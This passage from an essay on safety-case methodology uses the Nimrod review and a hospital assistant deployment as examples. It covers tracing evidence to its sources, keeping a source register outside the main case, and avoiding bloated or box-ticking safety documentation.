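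She must judge how much harm would result if the assertion were false, however unlikely that seems. If the rule took likelihood into account, the Nimrod team could have stopped at the word "Improbable", because a leak that almost never happens hardly seems worth a phone call.

It is usually reasonable to end the search at a check that relies on testimony, if the testimony comes from a source that many people use independently and that was written by people with no stake in the claim. For example, the pharmacists who check the answer key rely on the formulary for the right doses. Many other hospitals use the same formulary every day and have reason to report mistakes in it, and its editors gain nothing if this assistant is deployed.

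Sometimes the reviewer can't trace an assertion to its source because an engineer has left or a supplier refuses to answer. The reviewer should then write "source unknown". If the assertion is serious, the hospital needs other evidence for it or has to narrow its claim, for example by keeping the assistant off the kidney ward.

These rules still require judgment, and two reviewers may disagree about what is serious. Nine of the 19 practitioners mentioned this kind of subjectivity as an obstacle to assessing confidence. It would help if someone other than the safety case's author made the classification and wrote down the reason, so that a later reader could dispute it.

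### Keeping the record short

Safety cases are already too long, and tracing could make them longer. Haddon-Cave lists "bureaucratic length" first among the faults of military safety cases, and describes consultants who produced huge documents for their "thud factor" and yards-long GSN diagrams. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, uses the Nimrod to argue that a safety case that fully covered every source of failure would not convince anyone, because no evaluator would have the resources to find all its flaws. The Nimrod's safety case distracted readers from a simple requirement, that fuel and a source of ignition should not meet outside the combustion chamber.

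The extra work is also an obstacle. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners gave it as a reason for not using methods of assessing confidence. Diemert and colleagues mention one industrial case with about 500 elements. If 200 of those were evidence items, five answers for each would make 1,000 entries, and few people would read them.

Most of this material belongs outside the safety case. Haddon-Cave quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as saying that a safety case need only point to the methods used and to where the details are. The hospital can keep its answers in a separate register and put only a short label in the diagram, such as "Source: the supplier". The register should have one row per source, not per evidence item, because a few sources often support many items. Only assertions that would have serious consequences if false need all five answers.

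Tracing evidence to the testimony behind it will sometimes shorten the safety case. The hospital can delete the statement by the head of sales once it has the engineers' test log, and it can describe the answer key once instead of twice. Recording a conversation with the Nimrod's maintenance staff about fuel leaks would have taken a line or two.

Haddon-Cave also recommended that the military services write safety cases themselves instead of leaving them to industry, and that maintenance and operating staff play a major part. The same applies to the register, because if the hospital pays a consultant to fill it in, the consultant will learn where the evidence came from and the hospital may not.

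The register could still become another form that people fill in without thinking. Haddon-Cave complains that auditors of safety cases tend to examine the process instead of the substance, and an auditor who only checked that every cell was filled in would be doing the same. She should instead pick a few rows, call the people named in them and ask what they saw.
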